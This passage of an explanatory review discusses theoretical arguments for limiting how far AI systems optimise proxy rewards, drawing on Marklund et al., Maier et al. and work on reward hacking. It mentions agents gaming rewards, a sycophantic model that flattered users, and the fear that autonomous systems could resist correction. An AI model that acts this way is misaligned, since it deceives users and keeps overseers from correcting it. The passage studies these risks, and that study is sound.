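Each of these methods protects a particular agent against a particular kind of error, but two recent papers argue that sufficiently capable systems need some limit whatever proxy they pursue. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that knows its environment perfectly and uses a fixed reward function that scores outcomes.

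Marklund and colleagues begin by comparing two robots designed without any knowledge of the intended goal. A robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and does little harm. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function is more dangerous because it is competent, and it might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two robots' performance levels.

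They then prove a lower limit on how much information about human preferences a safe proxy must contain. In their simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the agent can attain only some of them. Nobody knows in advance which ones, so the proxy has to work as a contingency plan that ranks a safe outcome first among whatever turns out to be attainable. If v is the required chance of a safe outcome, s the share of outcomes that are safe, and p the chance that any given outcome is attainable, the proxy needs at least

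(1/p) × [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))] bits.

With v at 0.5, s at one in a thousand and p at one in a million, the requirement is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is small. It becomes prohibitive only with far more extreme figures. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. These are rough guesses, and the conclusion depends on them.

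The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about any other blackout. Real preferences have much more structure. A second theorem assumes the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the number of contingencies would remain huge, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work, and a defender of learnt rewards would look there for a counterargument.

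Their last theorem, Goldilocks' Law, concerns limits on capability. An agent can do better than an uninformed policy with some proxy and some strength of KL penalty, however little information about preferences the proxy is allowed to contain. The theorem requires that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. It supports the idea that limited optimisation can be useful, but it proves only that a suitable combination of proxy and penalty exists. A designer who already has a proxy cannot use the theorem to determine whether it is suitable or how strong the penalty should be.

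*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) makes a similar recommendation for different reasons. A trained model never fully satisfies its objective, because its network is finite, its data are incomplete and its training ends before reaching the optimum. The objective also never fully captures what the developer wants. Whether further optimisation helps or harms depends largely on whether the resulting discrepancy has a heavier tail than the true goal. These tails cannot be measured, because nobody can write down the true goal.

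Maier and colleagues conclude that the point where optimisation becomes harmful can't be located in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI should limit how far they optimise. They suggest stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's size so that it can't optimise further. They fear that once optimisation becomes harmful, increasingly autonomous systems would resist correction and people would permanently lose control of them.

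The argument for caution is stronger than the argument for any particular limit. Nobody can know that the tails are heavy if they can't be measured. Maier and colleagues accept this and call harmful optimisation only a plausible default, because the discrepancy can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy leaves open. Not knowing the tails justifies a safety margin, but it also makes it impossible to say how large the margin should be.

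### Costs, competitors and the unknown stopping point

Limits can make a system much less useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts the intuition that hacking a reward takes more optimisation than behaving as intended, but rejects a general limit on optimisation as unlikely to be worthwhile, because it would restrict all of an agent's planning, including the useful part. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the same drawback. They hope that an agent that keeps learning people's preferences while it acts could avoid it, but their theorems don't cover such an agent.

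Limiting only how far ahead an agent optimises may sacrifice less performance than a broader limit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes work by Farquhar and colleagues, who trained language model agents using approval as feedback, with no updates based on outcomes beyond a short horizon. The agents avoided multi-step reward hacking. Karwowski and colleagues also found that drops in true reward were less severe in short-sighted agents. However, an agent trained this way can't learn from the later results of a long plan, so it depends on an overseer who recognises a good step when it happens.

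Competition makes any such loss harder for a developer to accept. In the ten-hour example, the agent that trains to the end has a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than one stopped early. Customers who judge by the same proxy, perhaps a benchmark score or a first impression, will choose the worse agent. If they notice the true reward, the developer gains by stopping early, even without an agreement with its rivals. If the harm falls on other people, neither the developer nor its customers have much reason to accept a limit unless everyone has to.

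A developer who is willing to stop optimizing early still has to decide when. Gao and colleagues could see where the true reward peaked only because they had a "gold" reward model that stood in for it. A developer without one can ask people to rate samples during training and stop when the ratings fall. This works if the decline is gradual and the raters can see it. But most of the declines that Pan and colleagues saw were sudden, and the users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o before its release seemed to like it. OpenAI could restore the earlier version, but developers can't rely on trial and error where the first failure would be irreversible.
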